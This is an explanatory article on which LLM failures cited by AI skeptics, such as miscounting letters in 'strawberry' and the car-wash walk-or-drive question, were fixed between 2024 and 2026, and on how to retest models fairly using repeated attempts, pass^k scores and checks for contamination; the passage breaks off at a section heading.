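# Which AI Failures Cited by Skeptics Were Fixed and Which Persisted, 2024 to 2026

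## The dispute and the models it is about

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from a very large amount of text how to continue any text it is given. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini all run on such models. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, researchers have disagreed over whether the method behind it can lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI) or will hit a limit that more data and computing power cannot overcome. AGI is, roughly, a system that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do.

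Much of the dispute has been about specific failures. A model that writes working software miscounts the letters in a word, or gets a familiar riddle wrong after someone changes one detail, and a critic publishes the answer as evidence that something basic is missing. Defenders of current methods then point to a newer model that gets the same question right. These are capability failures, meaning tasks that a model gets wrong although people's abilities, or the model's other abilities, suggest they should be easy. The skeptics are people who hold that current methods will not by themselves produce robust general intelligence. Such skeptics may still find the models useful. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, expects LLMs to remain useful for coding, brainstorming and writing for at least a decade, and denies only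 that they are a direct route to AGI.

### The argument from failure

In its simplest form, the skeptics' argument is that a system with an ability can use it on easy cases, so a system that fails an easy case lacks the ability. Skeptics attribute this lack to how the system's makers built and trained it, and conclude that a larger system of the same kind will lack the ability too.

Marcus (2023), in *"Math is hard" — if you are an LLM*, based his whole argument on multiplication. A research team had trained MathGLM, a model with two billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), on 50 million arithmetic records and presented it as proof that a language model can calculate without a calculator. Marcus replied that 70 percent is a good score for basketball free throws but a terrible one for multiplication, where a problem such as 47323 × 19223 has only one right answer. He concluded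 from the errors that such models do not truly understand multiplication, and that no amount of training data will change this.

Both inferences are open to attack. People get easy things wrong too, and nobody concludes that they cannot reason. Marcus took up this objection when he discussed the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Researchers at Apple had reported that reasoning models fail at it as the number of discs grows. Many people also make mistakes with eight discs, which Marcus called a weakness in the Apple argument. He replied that people invented computers precisely to get long, tedious problems right, and that an AGI worth the name should combine human adaptability with a machine's reliability. That is a reasonable thing to want, but it makes failure at eight discs a reason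 not to trust the system with long, exact work, rather than evidence that it lacks something people have.

A wrong answer looks much the same whatever caused it, so showing that a failure comes from a built-in limit takes other evidence. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys the research and sorts failures into three types. Fundamental failures usually come from the architecture and appear across many tasks, limitations are confined to one domain, and robustness problems occur when a model does well until someone makes a minor change to the question. The survey cites two suspected causes of fundamental failures: the attention mechanism, which weighs the parts of the input, spreads its focus too thinly on complex tasks, and training on next-word prediction rewards completing statistical patterns over deliberate reasoning. But it defines a failure by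 the model's output alone, because the models' inner workings remain largely opaque, so calling a failure "fundamental" is a judgment about its cause that the wrong answer alone cannot settle.

### Who the skeptics are and what they say is missing

Marcus has argued since 1998 that neural networks generalize within the range of their training data and tend to break down outside it. He thinks they lack the ability to apply a rule to cases unlike their training examples, which he reported finding in seven-month-old infants in a 1999 experiment. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University who wrote the book *Rebooting AI* (2019) with him, has concentrated on common sense, the everyday knowledge of objects, people, time and cause.

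Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, says that LLMs lack planning and principled reasoning. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) calls what they do "universal approximate retrieval": they reconstruct plausible text word by word from what they have absorbed, and the result sometimes looks like reasoning. His evidence came from GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. To check the cause, his group disguised the names of the objects and actions in a planning problem. GPT-4's score collapsed, while ordinary planning programs were unaffected. He values the models as generators of ideas for an external program to verify. By the time of the Apple puzzle paper, he was telling Marcus that reasoning models learn to approximate the unfolding of an algorithm over longer and longer stretches, and that their failure to learn one reliably was not "a complete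 deal killer" for their use.

The Apple group has published two much-cited papers. The first, in 2024, tested models on school mathematics problems with altered names and numbers. *The Illusion of Thinking*, in 2025, tested them on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. The group's members think the models lack logical reasoning. Iman Mirzadeh, co-lead author of the puzzle paper, told Marcus that the models' limits were not the point, since humans have limits too. He said the group had examined the models' working, and "their process is not logical and intelligent."

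François Chollet, a software engineer who co-founded the ARC Prize, says the models cannot work out something new. His ARC-AGI tests give a few examples of a puzzle and ask the solver to infer the rule. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes ARC-AGI as a test of fluid reasoning. Chollet has called LLMs a dead end for AGI, and Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* repeats his estimate that OpenAI's influence set AGI back by five to ten years. He made the remark in a podcast interview early in the ARC Prize's history, before there were any models that reason at length.

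Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, says that language models lack a model of how the world works and cannot get one from predicting words alone. This summary of his position comes from Ephektikoi's *Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Will Prove in the End to be*, a dead end (2026), an opinion piece written with AI assistance, so it is a guide to the outline of LeCun's view but not to its details. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, has emphasized abstraction and analogy. The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) cites her 2021 work, which predates ChatGPT, alongside Marcus's among writings that treat reasoning as missing from AI systems.

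The skeptics disagree about what the models lack, so a fixed failure can be strong evidence against one skeptic's view and almost none against another's. For example, if a model learns to multiply large numbers, that is strong evidence against the claim that no amount of data will teach it to, but it does not affect LeCun's claim about world models.

### Tokens, training and tools

A model reads and writes text in tokens, each of which may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. It receives each token as one unit rather than letter by letter.

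In pretraining, the first stage of training, the network is given a long run of text and predicts the next token. The training procedure then adjusts the network to give the actual next token a higher probability. Kambhampati describes the model as learning the distribution of the n-th token given the n − 1 tokens before it. By that description, GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT, is roughly a 3001-gram model, which predicts each token from the 3,000 before it. Developers then train the network further on sample answers and people's ratings of its replies until it behaves as an assistant.

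Early chatbots mostly answered straight away. Researchers then found that a simple prompt such as "Let's think step by step" could improve the answers, because the model wrote out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, and each step became part of the text it used to predict the next. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, describes these as the first two stages of development, followed by a third in which developers trained models to think.

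That last stage uses reinforcement learning, in which developers give the model problems, let it make many attempts, and adjust it toward the attempts that succeed. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned in this way to write a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest*, an article on OpenAI's current models, explains that the training lets them try different approaches and catch their own mistakes. Marcus regards reasoning models as an attempt to rescue LLMs from their inherent limits. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that reasoning models have made earlier assumptions look fragile, even though the models do not "understand" in the philosophically demanding sense.

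In tool use, the model writes a request, such as to run code or search the web, and an ordinary program called the harness carries it out and returns the result as more text. The model and harness together make an agent. Infobae's *La gran mentira de la IA* (2026) compares the model to an expert locked in a room who can only pass slips of paper under the door, and the harness to someone outside who reads each slip and does the errand.

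People disagree about whether tools and long reasoning belong to the current paradigm, but everyone agrees on its core, a large neural network that developers pretrain on text and other data and then train further. In a November 2026 interview reported by Infobae, Marcus said that AI companies have surrounded their models with conventional programming since late 2023 and will not admit it. He considers this neurosymbolic AI, the mixture of neural networks and hand-written rules that he proposed in 2022. The same article cites an estimate by researchers at MBZUAI in Abu Dhabi and University College London that 98.4 percent of the code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, is infrastructure around a simple loop in which the program carries out the model's requests. The figure shows how much software companies now put around a model, but it is a poor measure of where the ability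 comes from because it leaves out the model itself. How the paradigm is defined still affects which failures count as fixed. If a model multiplies correctly by running a calculator, someone who counts tools as part of the paradigm will call the failure fixed, while Marcus can call it a concession to his view.

### Four generations of models

A published failure is evidence about the models tested, and models have changed quickly. The table groups the main models by date, with representative examples.

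| Generation | Examples, with release dates | How they answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-class chat models | GPT-4 (March 2023), GPT-4o (May 2024), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | At once, unless the user asks for steps |
| First reasoning model | o1 (preview September 2024, full version December 2024) | After a long chain of thought |
| Reasoning models of 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 (January), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February), o3 (April), GPT-5 (August), Gemini 3 (November), GPT-5.2 (December) | With long reasoning, often as an option |
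| Frontier models of 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon (September), Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claude Fable 5.2 (all in use in November) | With adjustable reasoning, often with tools |

Google and OpenAI released five models between November 10 and 18, 2026. Google released Carbon on November 10, a search model named Hydrogen on November 12 and Neon on November 18, according to Wattan News Agency's Arabic report *3 نماذج في 8 أيام*. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra together on November 17, according to Mynavi News' *ChatGPTに「GPT-6.2」が登場* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 was also out by November 18, when an independent ranking placed Neon third behind Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Those two were still the leading models on November 27, when Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi collected users' verdicts on them. Older models also remain in service. Business Today's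 *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* notes that Anthropic still recommends Claude Opus 5.5 for everyday work.

Research lags behind model releases, and newspapers lag further. The 2026 survey by Song and colleagues uses GPT-4o and o1-mini, both from 2024, as its examples of newer models when it discusses the ability to infer other people's beliefs. *La ilusión de la inteligencia*, a column published in El Español on December 1, 2026, presented the Apple group's 2024 result on altered mathematics problems as a finding about language models in general.

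### One name, several settings

Even the name of a current product does not identify what produced an answer. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025 as Instant, Thinking and Pro, according to SunStar's *OpenAI releases new upgraded version of its GPT-5 model amid intensifying competition* (2025). An answer from "GPT-5.2" could therefore come at once or after long reasoning. In November 2026 the label "GPT-6.2" in ChatGPT's ordinary chat meant a version of GPT-6.2 Sol that OpenAI had tuned for conversation, and Mynavi News lists results for it at four levels of reasoning effort. Only paying customers had this version at launch, so two people who put the same riddle to "ChatGPT" on the same afternoon might have been testing different models.

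A model's score can depend heavily on its settings, and even more on the harness. Wattan News Agency reports that Neon scored 60 on the independent Artificial Analysis index at its default thinking level and 61 at its highest. But on SWE-sweep, a programming test, it scored 12.8 percent in a minimal harness and 39 percent inside Google's own development platform, according to Google's published results. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on ARC-AGI-3, the interactive version of Chollet's test, in the standard harness and 100 percent in one adapted to its provider, according to ARC Prize figures reproduced by thezvi. Both scores are verified, so a skeptic could accurately cite the lower one and an enthusiast the higher.

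Some researchers now test models both with and without reasoning and tools. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) tests models on 1,040 planning questions under three conditions. In the first, the model sees examples that show only final answers, which encourages it to answer directly. In the second, the examples include the steps, and the model's thinking mode is on. In the third, the model works inside an agent harness that lets it read and write files, and it is instructed to write down each state of the problem as it searches. A model that fails only in the first condition has trouble answering directly, while failure in all three is much stronger evidence for the skeptic's case.

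More reasoning does not always help, either. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) compares reasoning and non-reasoning models on questions where everyday inference sometimes departs from textbook logic. The reasoning models were nearly perfect where the two agree, but matched everyday reasoning much less often where they diverge. The Apple group found something similar in 2025. According to Dubach's summary in *Not All AI Skeptics Think Alike* (2025), standard models outperformed reasoning models on the group's simplest puzzles and used fewer tokens.

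## When a failure counts as fixed

People often call a failure fixed when a newer model gets a skeptic's example right, but they can mean different things by "fixed." The model may have passed only an item test, by correctly answering the exact published question. A variant test is harder because the model must answer new, unpublished questions, which testers make by changing names, numbers or a detail in the original. A family test is the hardest because the model must correctly answer every question that calls for the same ability, every time.

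### The car-wash question

In early 2026 many people asked chatbots whether they should walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away (100 in some versions) to wash their car. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but most models advised walking because the distance was short. According to IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, AI skeptics on social media took this as confirmation that AI isn't so intelligent after all.

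In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked each model the question through Opper, a commercial gateway to many companies' models. On a single try, 11 of the 53 chose driving, the correct answer. He then asked each model ten more times, and only five, including Claude Opus 4.6, were right every time. GPT-5, which had been right on the single try, was right seven times out of ten. Perplexity's Sonar had also been right on the single try but was then wrong all ten times.

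Claude Opus 4.6 passes the item test, but it does much worse on related questions. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) built 1,145 requests containing numbers that could prompt a model to calculate, even though an obvious fact makes the plan impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or filling up a battery-electric car at a petrol station. Opus 4.6 pointed out the problem and declined to go along with the plan in 44.5 percent of the requests. Opus 4.7, the best of the 12 models tested, did so in 54.8 percent.

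These requests are related to the car-wash question but aren't strict variants of it, since the right response is to reject the plan instead of choosing the better of two options. The researchers also kept requests that a strong model had failed, so 44.5 percent doesn't measure how often Opus 4.6 would succeed in everyday use. But a model that misses more than half of them clearly fails a family test. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) supports the same conclusion with questions closer to the original. It covers 14 models, with ten attempts per question, on cases where an unstated requirement overrules a rule of thumb. The models averaged 61.5 percent when something had to be physically present, like the car, and between 81.7 and 93.3 percent on the other kinds of requirement.

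People would fail a family test too. The company Rapidata put the car-wash question to 10,000 people for Wunderlich, and 71.5 percent correctly chose driving. So, as with the Tower of Hanoi, a model can fail such a test without lacking any ability that people have.

### At least once, or every time

Two scores measure this difference. Pass@k is the share of tasks a model solves at least once in k attempts, and pass^k is the share it solves in all k. Pass@k suits programming, where automatic tests can pick out a working attempt. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k for work an agent has to get right consistently.

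If a model has a 97 percent chance of solving any task on any attempt, and one result doesn't change the odds of the next, its chance of four successes in a row is 0.97⁴, or about 89 percent, and its chance of sixteen in a row is about 61 percent. But its chance of at least one success in four attempts is 1 − 0.03⁴, which is over 99.999 percent. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) found that the top five current models got 96 to 98 percent per attempt on easy questions, but averaged only 85.8 percent when they had to be right consistently across attempts and closely related questions.

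The arithmetic changes if errors cluster on certain tasks. Each model in this table averages 97 percent over 100 tasks.

| Where the errors fall | One attempt | pass^4 | pass^16 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly: every task has a 97% success rate | 97% | 89% | 61% | about 100% |
| On 10 tasks, each with a 70% success rate | 97% | 92% | 90% | about 100% |
| On 3 tasks that the model always gets wrong | 97% | 97% | 97% | 97% |

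Clustering raises pass^k because repeated attempts don't lower the score on tasks that the model always solves. In the last row, pass@16 is 97 percent because the model would not solve the other 3 percent of tasks with any number of attempts.

In practice, a model's errors cluster on particular tasks. GPT-4o succeeded in 61 percent of single attempts at τ-bench's retail tasks. If its attempts had been independent and every task equally hard, it would have succeeded eight times in a row about 2 percent of the time. It actually did so 25 percent of the time, according to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which labels this pass^8 score "pass@8". *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports newer results from 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.31 percent of attempts, and its pass^20 was 46.89 percent, so it did nearly half of the tasks almost without fail and did badly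 on most of the rest. Moonshot's Kimi-K3 solved 93.89 percent of the tasks at least once, but its pass^20 was 17.60 percent.

Astra's failures look more like tasks it can't do, at least in that setting, while Kimi-K3 evidently can do nearly everything on the list, but not reliably.

Testers can estimate pass^k from more than k attempts. If a model succeeds in nine of ten attempts at a task, 126 of the 210 possible sets of four attempts contain only successes, so its estimated pass^4 is 60 percent. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that when every attempt succeeds, the estimated error is zero, but the true chance of success may still be below one. A model that is right 90 percent of the time will get a perfect score in about 35 percent of ten-attempt tests, so some of Wunderlich's five perfect models may be less reliable than they look.

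### Retesting only the failures

If a model gets each of 100 questions right half the time, a critic who asks each question once will find about 50 failures. If someone retests the same model a year later on only those 50 questions, it will get about 25 right, and half of the failures will appear fixed even though the model has not changed. Retesting the other 50 questions would produce about 25 new failures, canceling the apparent gain.

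The effect is stronger for better models. If a model has a 97 percent chance of getting each question right, it will miss about three in 100, and on a retest it will usually get all three right, so they will look fixed. If it instead fails the same three every time, the retest will show no improvement. Viral failures are especially likely to look fixed in this way, because thousands of users ask questions and the ones who post screenshots are those who got a strange answer.

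In Wunderlich's test, Zhipu's GLM-4.7 got the car-wash question wrong on the single try, then right six times out of ten. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (2026) measures the same effect on a larger scale, in a test of whether written instructions called skills help AI agents. Where a skill seemed to do harm, the average loss was 56.2 percentage points on the attempts used to identify those cases, but 9.9 points on separate attempts at the same cases. So the skills did some real harm, but most of the apparent loss came from selecting cases for their bad results.

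Marcus and Davis (2020) published 157 tests of GPT-3 in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, later gave a newer version six of the prompts that GPT-3 had failed, and it got four right. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus quotes Davis's reply that Alexander had tested only examples the old version got wrong, "so he couldn't detect backsliding," which is when a newer model fails an item that an older one passed.

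Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, then ran 80 examples on the newer version, including those the old one had passed. The success rate was 50 percent, compared with 45 percent in 2020. When asked how many frogs are on a log if it starts with six, two leave and three join, GPT-3 correctly answered seven in 2020 but answered five in 2022.

That is a much smaller improvement than four out of six. It is also weak evidence, because they ran each prompt once at a setting that adds randomness. Both the frog answer and a five-point rise on 80 prompts could be chance. The original 157 tests were a selected sample too. Marcus and Davis had tried their prompts on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped the ones it answered sensibly, without counting them. The 45 percent is therefore a score on prompts picked for being hard, and it can't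 show how often GPT-3 failed at common sense in general.

Davis was right about the method, though, and later measurements support him. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared two small open models, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, asking each question ten times. The newer model averaged 1.6 points higher. Among questions the older model had rarely got right, 163 improved reliably and none got worse. Among those it had nearly always got right, 105 got worse and none improved. Retesting only the older model's failures would have shown the 163 gains and missed the 105 losses. Cacioli notes that part of this pattern is unavoidable, because scores near zero have little room to fall and scores near 100 have little room to rise.

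Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, ran a similar test on commercial models, putting 900 questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 50 times each. They counted a question as changed only if its success rate moved by at least 20 points and the change was unlikely to be due to chance. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average on hard olympiad mathematics rose 7.3 points, but 6 percent of the questions got reliably worse. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the average fell 4.1 points, with 15 percent of the questions worse and 9 percent better. In all nine comparisons they made, some questions got better and others got worse. These rates are probably higher than a random set of questions would give, because Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models scored neither very high nor very low. The GPT-6 models came out too late to be included.

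Newer models can also do worse than older ones on the kind of easy question skeptics cite. Machines Do It Better's *Same Questions. New Models. Mixed Results* (January 2026) reported a small informal test in which eight OpenAI models each answered the same questions five times. GPT-5 got everything right, while GPT-5.2 consistently miscounted the r's in "strawberries".

### What a fair retest needs

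A fair retest gives both the old and new models every question several times, including the questions the old model passed. In 1,868 of Xu and Wu's comparisons, the success rate on a question did not meaningfully change. If they had judged by one randomly chosen answer from each model, 25 of those questions would have looked fixed and 26 broken. They would also have caught only 87 of the 202 reliable declines.

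An old model may no longer be available to rerun, because companies retire models on published schedules. Xu and Wu released every answer they collected so that others can rescore the results after the models are gone. Few people who post a failure do this, so years later there may be nothing to compare a new answer with.

The instructions given with the question have to stay the same too. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car-wash question 20 times under each of six conditions. The model scored zero with no added instructions, 85 percent when told to set out the situation, task, action and result before answering, and 100 percent with a fuller set of instructions. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports a follow-up on Claude Sonnet 4.6. That model scored 100 percent with the same reasoning instruction by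 itself, but 0 percent when the instruction was inside one longer prompt and 30 percent when it was inside another.

Reasoning settings can mislead in the same way. *The Carwash Test, Part II*, by chorrocks, found that four GPT models, from 5.2 to 5.5, gave the same wrong answer word for word with thinking turned off. Anyone who compared GPT-5.2 without thinking to GPT-5.5 with it could mistake the change of setting for a better model. Changes to tools, such as a calculator or web search, or to the scoring rule can also mislead. On Xu and Wu's instruction-following test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 under strict scoring but only 0.04 points lower under scoring that ignored small differences in format.

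New variants should include some with the opposite answer. Someone who only wants to ask the car wash about its prices should walk, and a model that has just learned to answer "drive" will get this wrong. When *The Model Says Walk* removed the hidden requirement from its questions, accuracy dropped for 11 of the 14 models, to 73.9 percent on average. This suggests that some of the earlier right answers came from a default answer. The evidence is limited, however, because few of the rewritten questions differed from the originals only in that respect.

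### Contamination and patches

A model can also pass an item test because the test questions or their answers were in its training data, which is called contamination. This can happen without any cheating, because once a failure becomes famous, people explain the right answer online, and a later model may train on what they wrote. A developer patches a failure by deliberately aiming training or instructions at the known failing item rather than at the ability it tests.

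Marcus raised this suspicion in 2022, when he wrote that OpenAI might have added specific examples to its secret training data. Alexander had also considered this, so he tried a similar question alongside each original to check that OpenAI hadn't added Marcus's questions by hand. Trying similar questions is still the main check available to outsiders. If a model answers the famous question correctly but fails new ones that seem equally hard, contamination or a patch is a likely explanation, though the new questions may be harder in some way the testers missed. Questions written after the model's release are the safest, since they can't have been in its training data.

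Developers can search their training data for the question and look up which examples and instructions they added. Outsiders can find out whether a question was on the web, but *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) warns that this doesn't prove it was in a particular model's training data. Outsiders also usually can't see a chat product's hidden instructions, which matters because Jo found that a few lines of instructions can take a model from never answering the car-wash question correctly to nearly always doing so. Access was even tighter in 2020, when OpenAI refused to let Marcus and Davis use GPT-3 and they had to ask another researcher to run their tests.

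Outsiders can also look for statistical signs that developers optimize models for particular tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models' abilities on nine tests that developers may optimize for with their abilities on ten others. It finds no statistically significant evidence of such optimization or of selective reporting. This is mildly reassuring about large benchmarks, but the comparison would not detect a patch for one famous riddle.

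Some fixes fall between a patch and a real improvement. A developer who learns that its model miscounts letters may train it on thousands of generated counting exercises. If the model then counts correctly in words that did not appear in training, it has passed a variant test, and it would be odd to deny that the failure was fixed just because a skeptic's example prompted the work. A skeptic can still object that the developer had to be told about the gap, and that the next gap will need the same treatment.

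## Counting letters in words

By late August 2024, people were posting screenshots of chatbots that said the word "strawberry" has two r's instead of three. *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* (2024), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, collected several of them. In one conversation, a user spelled the word out and counted three r's. ChatGPT replied that the user had "cleverly split up the word" and that there were still only two. The writer John Scalzi complained that a chatbot agreed on the right number but went back to the wrong one when he asked again in the same conversation.

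### Why the letters are hard to get at

The usual explanation is that the model never receives individual letters. A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens using a fixed list of common letter sequences. GPT-4o's tokenizer cuts "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry", according to *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (Fu, Ferrando and colleagues, 2024). The model receives a number for each token and looks up a list of values for that number, which training has shaped to reflect how people use the token. None of these values stands for a letter, so the two r's in "berry" appear nowhere in the input. Developers accept this because a model that worked letter by letter would have to make many more predictions to write the same text.

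To count the r's in "strawberry" immediately, a model must have learned that "st" contains no r, "raw" contains one and "berry" contains two, and must add these counts while producing a single token. This is hard, but training text does contain information about spelling, such as dictionary entries and people spelling out their names.

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, looked for letter counts inside twelve open models with between two and nine billion parameters. They gave each model an unfinished sentence, such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", and took the most probable next token as its answer. The right answers were split evenly among one, two and three, so guessing would score 33 percent, and the models did little better. The Gemma and Qwen models mostly answered "1". But a simple classifier trained on the models' internal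 values could read the letter count from the early and middle layers, even for words it had not seen. A few components in the last layers then lowered the probability of the right answer. The classifier's success doesn't prove that the models would ever use the count, and these were small models that had to answer without intermediate steps. Still, the result is evidence against the claim that a model working on tokens has no access to letters.

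Spelling the word out removes most of the difficulty. Each letter the model writes becomes a separate token in its input, so it can add one to its count at each r. According to *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024), most models answered that "strawberry" has two r's, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o answered three if the user first asked for the letters in order and then asked how many r's were in that list. OpenAI's o1-preview, the first reasoning model, which was code-named Strawberry, split the word into letters and checked its answer without such prompting, in about 22 seconds.

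### From "strawberry" to "seventeen"

Other new models were inconsistent. Language Log's *AI counting again* (December 2024) reported that Gemini 2.0 Experimental Advanced still found two r's, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental and Grok 2 found three. Both successful models then badly miscounted the 50 e's in the first sentence of the Declaration of Independence.

Letter counting drew attention again in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and users asked ChatGPT how many b's are in "blueberry". It answered three instead of two, and in one widely shared conversation it repeated the error each time the user objected. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that the router, the software that decides which version of the model handles a question, had been broken at the time.

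One programmer tested whether the router was to blame by asking ten models both questions many times, with no added instructions. On 100 attempts each at "strawberry", nine models were right every time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes said two and sometimes four. On 274 attempts at "blueberry", most models again had a perfect score, including some that did no separate reasoning. But GPT-5 Chat, the conversational version of GPT-5, was often wrong, and it did equally badly over a direct connection to OpenAI that bypassed the router. In some of its right answers, it first said there were three b's, then corrected itself when it went through the letters.

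One model answered the "strawberry" question correctly 100 times out of 100 but kept failing on "blueberry". Contamination of the training data or a patch for that one question would produce this pattern. At least two other models also made mistakes on "blueberry" after a perfect score on "strawberry". But most models were right every time on both, so memorizing one word can't explain their success.

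GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, seems to have become worse at counting letters. *GPT-5.2 still counts two r's in strawberry* (Gülen, 2025) reported that ChatGPT counted two r's in both "strawberry" and "raspberry", while Claude, Gemini, Grok, Copilot, Perplexity and Qwen all got "strawberry" right. The article is weak evidence by itself because it doesn't give the number of attempts or say whether ChatGPT was using Instant or Thinking, but a small test by Machines Do It Better the following month also suggests a decline. Gülen's explanation is that the model counts one r in "berry" because the word is a single token. That can't be the whole cause, since he also says that the GPT-5 models split text the same way, and GPT-5 Chat had answered correctly in all 100 attempts.

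On April 28, 2026, ChatGPT's official account on X announced that it could "at long last" count the r's in "strawberry". Users then tried "cranberry", which also has three, and one of them got the answer one. In a test for TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass the simple 'how many "r"s...' test* (2026), GPT-5.5 was right about "strawberry" but counted only two r's in "cranberry". The article suggests that OpenAI may have hard-coded the famous answer. That is possible, but the two wrong answers would also fit a model that gets most words right and some wrong, or one trained on hundreds of articles about the strawberry question.

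A month later, Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above search results, counted two p's in "Google". *Google AI Overviews draws criticism after failing to spell basic words* (Shrivastava) dates the case to late May and adds that the feature counted one r in "poop". Google said that counting within words was a known challenge for LLMs and that it was working on the problem. When the reporter for PC Gamer's *'There are two 'P's in the word Google'* asked how many r's are in "enigmatic", the answer was one, followed by a correct spelling with no r. The spelling didn't help because a model writes from left to right and had already given its answer. The problem was still there on June 3, when Yank-Jacobs (2026) reported in *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count* that ChatGPT had also miscounted the n's in the days of the week.

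The latest viral case, from September 13, 2026, is a video by the content creator Husk in which ChatGPT's voice mode says that it runs on GPT-6 and that "seventeen" has three e's instead of four. According to Landymore (2026), in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User*, the program spelled the word correctly about five times and kept its answer. An OpenAI employee explained that voice mode runs on an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can pass a question to a stronger model but had not done so. Asked why a user's objections did not trigger this, the employee conceded that it was a good point. So the case isn't evidence against GPT-6, although users could easily have thought it was because voice mode said it ran on that model.

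### Tests on many words

Viral examples are selected for being wrong, so they can't show how often models miscount. *LLM The Genius Paradox* (October 2024) found that both open and commercial models struggled with four kinds of question about 500 randomly chosen words, including how many times a letter occurs in a word and how long the word is.

Fu and colleagues tested eight models on 10,000 words. GPT-4o did best, with errors on 17 percent of the words, and most of the others failed on more than half. The test was stricter than the strawberry question because a model had to count every letter in the word and reply immediately in a fixed format, and one wrong count made the whole word wrong. The prompt used "strawberry" as its example and gave the right number of r's but left out the t.

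Fu and colleagues then looked at which words the models miscounted. How common a word was made almost no difference, which counts against the idea that models stumble on unfamiliar tokens. Yank-Jacobs also doubts that idea, because "strawberry" is a very common word. Errors correlated most strongly with the number of repeated letters (0.45 to 0.72) and much less with the number of tokens (0.14 to 0.30). Fu and colleagues took this as a sign that tokenization is not the fundamental cause. But the number of tokens is a poor measure of how much the tokenizer hides, because a word cut into many small pieces reveals more of its spelling than a word of the same length in one piece.

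*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, October 2026), the newest systematic test, compared English words with random strings of the same length. Tokenizers pack about 3.2 letters of an English word into each token but only 1.9 letters of a random string, because random strings contain few of the letter sequences in the tokenizers' vocabularies. Of 197 comparisons, 25 showed a clear difference, and the random strings were easier in 23 of those. They would have been harder if the models mainly lacked practice with strange words.

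The test covers eight open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. None of its six tasks is exactly the strawberry question, but the closest are checking whether a string contains a given letter and counting its letters. When models counted the letters in English words with no worked examples and thinking turned off, accuracy fell from 97.7 percent for words of one token to 46.2 percent for words of six or more. With thinking on, it fell from 100 to 75 percent. Part of the drop must come from length, since words with more tokens are longer. In one error, Gemma4-31B counted eleven letters in the ten-letter word "undeclared".

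With four worked examples, Qwen3.5 got the length right 69.8 percent of the time at 2 billion parameters and 95.8 percent at 27 billion. Datta and colleagues had found no such gain between 2 and 9 billion, but they tested older models on a different question. The hardest task in *SyntaxBench* gives two positions in a text of 200 to 500 words and asks for the characters between them. A one-line program can do this, but most people would lose count, and the best model scored 6.75 percent.

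The evidence here suggests that most models have answered the published question correctly since about August 2025, though the failure returned in GPT-5.2. Most models given the repeated "blueberry" test passed it, but consumer products still failed on individual new words at least three times in 2026. Nothing published so far shows that letter tasks in general are fixed. Larni and colleagues left out the large commercial models, and GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2 do not seem to have been tested on many words. They would probably do very well with long reasoning turned on, since GPT-4 could already answer the "strawberry" question correctly when told to list the letters.

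### A problem with the input, or with reasoning?

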